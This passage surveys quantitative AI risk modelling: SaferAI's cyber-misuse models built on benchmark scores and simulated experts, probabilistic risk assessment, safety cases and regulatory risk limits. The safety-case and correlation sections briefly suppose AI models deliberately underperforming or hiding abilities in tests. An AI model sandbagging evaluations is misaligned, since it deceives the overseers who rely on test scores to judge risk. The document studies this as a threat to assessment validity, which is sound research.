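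Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Existing lists for cybersecurity give 560 combinations, far too many to model. They drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favour attacks that have been common and that AI would probably help with. They accept that this may overlook entirely new kinds of attack.

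They then build a model of each scenario from four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. An attempt succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the team multiplies the chances of the steps, each of which assumes that the step before it worked. Where attackers can try two independent routes and need only one to work, the formula is

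$$P = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

If a fake email gets attackers into a network 20% of the time and a software flaw does so 10% of the time, attackers who try both get in 28% of the time.

Splitting a scenario more finely makes each step easier to estimate and shows where a defence would help most, but it can also leave out part of the risk. An expert who estimates how often a state-backed group gets into a network can draw on general knowledge of such break-ins. If the team splits that estimate into specific routes, the total omits any route the team fails to think of.

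The third step is to estimate a baseline, the risk without AI, from past incidents and other statistics. An expert in the field then reviews the estimate. To test this review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and subtler errors might get through.

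The team next selects key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for a risk nobody can measure directly. It uses benchmark scores, because testers can produce them cheaply for every new AI model. Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they cost more and their results soon go out of date.

Experts then translate benchmark scores into inputs for the risk model. They might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a particular coding task were the hardest that its AI model could reliably solve. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a new AI model comes out, an assessor can look up its score and read off the corresponding risk without reconvening the panel.

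Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers. In each run, the computer draws every input from the same expert's ranges, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others too. Mixing experts at random would cancel some of the pessimism and make the total look more certain than it is.

### Nine models of cyber misuse

In a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They considered 24 benchmarks and kept two. Many of the others used multiple-choice questions, which are unlike a real attack, or relied on another AI model to mark the answers.

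Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and their difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team used Cybench mainly for steps that involve cryptography or the creative use of tools, and BountyBench for breaking into working systems. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), although several of the scenarios depend on it.

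Human experts provided estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The model has ten inputs and each benchmark supplies five tasks, so every expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence in that range, so each expert had to give 200 numbers. Under the IDEA protocol, they did this twice, before and after an online discussion. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

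For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. The expected damage from amateur phishing rose most, because AI can write personalised emails and gather information about victims. AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise the damage further. No single quantity explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause in any of them. The two ransomware scenarios gave no clear sign that AI would let criminals move from small firms to large ones.

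In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, while the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ones. In the worked example, replacing the range of $5.5 million to $164 million with a narrow one around $30 million would lower the mean from $51 million to about $30 million, even if AI made no difference. Some of the reported reductions may therefore come from the shape of the ranges rather than from any effect of AI on attackers.

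The ransomware scenario for small firms allows a direct comparison of human and simulated experts. As in the Scalable Delphi study, the simulated experts came closer to the human answers on probabilities (within 6% on average) than on quantities such as the number of attackers (up to 70% lower). Because these differences multiply, the human panel's estimate of how much AI adds to the total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimate. Eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts alone, so the risk totals for those eight may be much too low.

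Both the human and the simulated experts made mistakes. One human expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The simulated experts sometimes expected less help from an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though their instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones.

The models could overstate the risk because they leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers can get around every safeguard. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. Even these comparisons require care, because differences between scenarios may partly reflect how the simulated experts handle uncertainty.

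The indicators are also going out of date. The team took a Cybench score of 55% as the state of the art, but the best score had reached 82% by the end of 2025. An assessor can still look up the risk at the higher score, which is the main advantage of mapping scores to risk in advance. But once AI models solve every task, the benchmark cannot measure further improvement.

The small-firm ransomware model implies that each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security firms should be able to test this prediction against their own data, though it would be hard to prove that AI had caused any increase.

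### Probabilistic risk assessment and safety cases

SaferAI does not claim that its method works for diffuse harms such as job losses or bias, which have no attacker and no clear sequence of steps. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to cover a much wider range of harms. They start from probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's method of tracing and quantifying sequences of failures, and change it in two main ways.

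The first change is to the search for hazards. An AI model has no list of parts to inspect, so assessors examine the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They take one aspect at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while the rest stay fixed, and ask what harm would become possible. They consider harms from failure and also harms from competence, where the system succeeds at something dangerous.

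Assessors then trace how each hazard could spread. For example, a diagnostic AI system might be slightly less accurate for one group of patients. The small harms would add up as more doctors use it, other hospitals adopt similar systems with the same flaw, and medical practice comes to depend on these systems. SaferAI's formula of attackers, attempts and damage would not fit this case because there is no attacker.

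The other change replaces exact probabilities with broad bands. Assessors choose a severity level and a likelihood level from tables with reference examples, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook turns the results into a report card with separate ratings for different kinds of risk.

Bands make it obvious that the estimates are rough, but they can hide real improvements. If each band covers a factor of ten, losses of $30 million and $17 million both fall in the band from $10 million to $100 million, so the trial in the worked example would not change the rating. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this lack of detail and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is sensible when looking for neglected risks, but bands work poorly for deciding between two safeguards.

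Some evidence, such as an auditor's opinion of how well a company ran its tests, can't be used as a factor in a multiplication. It can be included in a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. The main claim might be that a chatbot cannot help an amateur carry out a ransomware attack, supported by claims that testers covered all the necessary skills, that the tests showed the model's full abilities, and that nobody could greatly improve the model after release. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases.

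A risk model can supply part of the evidence for a safety case, for instance by showing which steps of an attack matter most. The safety case makes the reasoning behind a release decision explicit, so that critics can challenge a particular claim. But a long argument needs very strong support at every point. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent claims and each is 99% certain, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The claims are also rarely independent. A model that deliberately did badly in tests would undermine every claim that relied on a test score.

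### Weak points in the combination

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the questions raised at a workshop with 22 experts. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, so this account of the methods' weaknesses comes partly from people who developed them.

Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. In the worked example, perfect correlation between the three inputs would widen the range before the trial from $5.5–164 million to $1.9–480 million and raise the mean from $51 million to about $120 million.

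Modelling the connections is difficult because their number grows quickly. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* inputs, so five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others, can represent the connections. But an event with ten yes-or-no causes may need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, and a standard network cannot contain loops, such as attackers and defenders reacting to each other. SaferAI uses Bayesian networks but leaves out many links, such as the one between the number of attackers and the chance of success, though more criminals would presumably try an attack that works more often.

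The same people and assumptions can also influence several inputs at once. In SaferAI's human study, nine experts estimated every input, so an exaggerated belief in AI's usefulness would raise their estimates of the number of attackers, the success rate and the damage together. If AI models hide their abilities in tests, all nine scenarios will understate the risk. Simulated experts add circularity, because an AI system is then estimating the danger posed by the same kind of system.

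Leaving a scenario unmodelled has the same effect on the total as assuming that its risk is zero. SaferAI also leaves unmodelled routes out of its formulas for simplicity. If its nine scenarios accounted for a third of all AI-enabled cybercrime losses, the true total would be three times their sum. Workshop participants therefore suggested treating many such results as lower bounds, which can show that a risk is too high but not that a system is safe.

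A longer list of steps also doesn't necessarily make an estimate more accurate. If experts estimate that each of the ten steps in an attack succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack has an estimated 35% chance of success. If they are five percentage points too low on every step, the true figure is 60%, and if they are five points too high, it is 20%. Few experts can tell 85% from 95% for a step that nobody has measured. Participants in the workshop doubted that extra detail was worthwhile with such poor data, since it can create false confidence.

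Rare extreme losses are another difficulty. SaferAI asks experts how uncertain they are about the average damage, not how much damage the worst attack in a century might do. A few enormous attacks may account for much of the expected loss, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling them separately. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

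Jackson and colleagues could not say how to validate a model of a catastrophe that has never happened, but researchers can at least test parts of it. Before a controlled trial of novice hackers, for instance, they could publish the risk model's prediction and then compare it with the result. They can also vary each input to see which ones change the conclusion, though a conclusion that stays the same may still be wrong. Criminals are adopting AI for routine work, so there will be fewer attacks without it to serve as a baseline.

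The workshop favoured building several models of the same risk, as climate scientists do. Two models might give different figures for the total damage but both show that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another. That shared result may be enough for a decision, but it is convincing only if the models use different experts and evidence.

Participants also thought assessors should update a model after an important change, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack. A fixed yearly review might come too late, or waste effort when nothing has changed.

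Participants did not settle who should do this work. Some wanted AI companies to build the basic models and outsiders to challenge them. An organisation that sells services to a company should not also audit it. Publishing every detail could help attackers, so participants suggested publishing the general findings and sharing the sensitive parts only with trusted bodies.

### Comparing an estimate with a limit

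Some industries set a numerical limit on risk. In aviation, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Özcan writes in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, and developers have to show that they meet it. In AI, companies mostly decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable and whether they meet it.

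Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks rarely set a numerical limit on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that they mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. For example, a company might promise stronger security once its model can give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. Such a rule is easier to apply than a limit on deaths, but it doesn't show how much risk remains with the safeguards in place, or whether that risk is acceptable.

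*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria that draw on practice in high-risk industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores were low, but those industries took decades to approach the ideal that the criteria describe, so the scores show how far AI companies have to go more than how careless they are. Six companies, including Mistral AI, had promised a framework but not published one.

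Many companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to some baseline, but the baseline varies between companies. In the worked example before the trial, AI raises the expected loss from $10 million to $30 million, so the model's marginal risk is $20 million compared with a world without AI. If criminals could already cause $27 million in losses with last year's models, its marginal risk compared with those models is only $3 million. With that second baseline, each release in a series could pass because it adds little risk, while the total risk kept growing.

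The Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act covers four systemic risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation (*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, 2025). Companies do not have to sign the code, but those that comply with it are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

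The Code requires companies to define measurable risk tiers and a level of unacceptable risk, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that it gives too little guidance on how to do so. The Code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what would qualify. Two companies could therefore both follow the Code and still calculate risk very differently.

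California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, is more specific about severity. It concerns risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. To compare a risk model's output with a limit, a company also needs a maximum probability for events that severe.

Murray and colleagues suggest deriving the limits for individual scenarios from an overall limit. For example, a regulator might tolerate $500 million in yearly losses from AI-enabled ransomware and estimate that attacks on small firms account for a fifth of those losses. The limit for that scenario would be $100 million. The regulator would also have to say how sure a company must be of staying below it.

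Suppose the rule allows at most a 5% chance that the expected loss exceeds $100 million. In the worked example, the chance is 12% before the trial and 0.6% after it, so the trial changes the result from a fail to a pass. But if attempts, success rates and losses are perfectly correlated, the chance after the trial is 7.5%, and the company still fails. A regulator that sets a numerical limit therefore also needs rules for calculating the estimate, including how to treat correlated inputs and scenarios that nobody has modelled.
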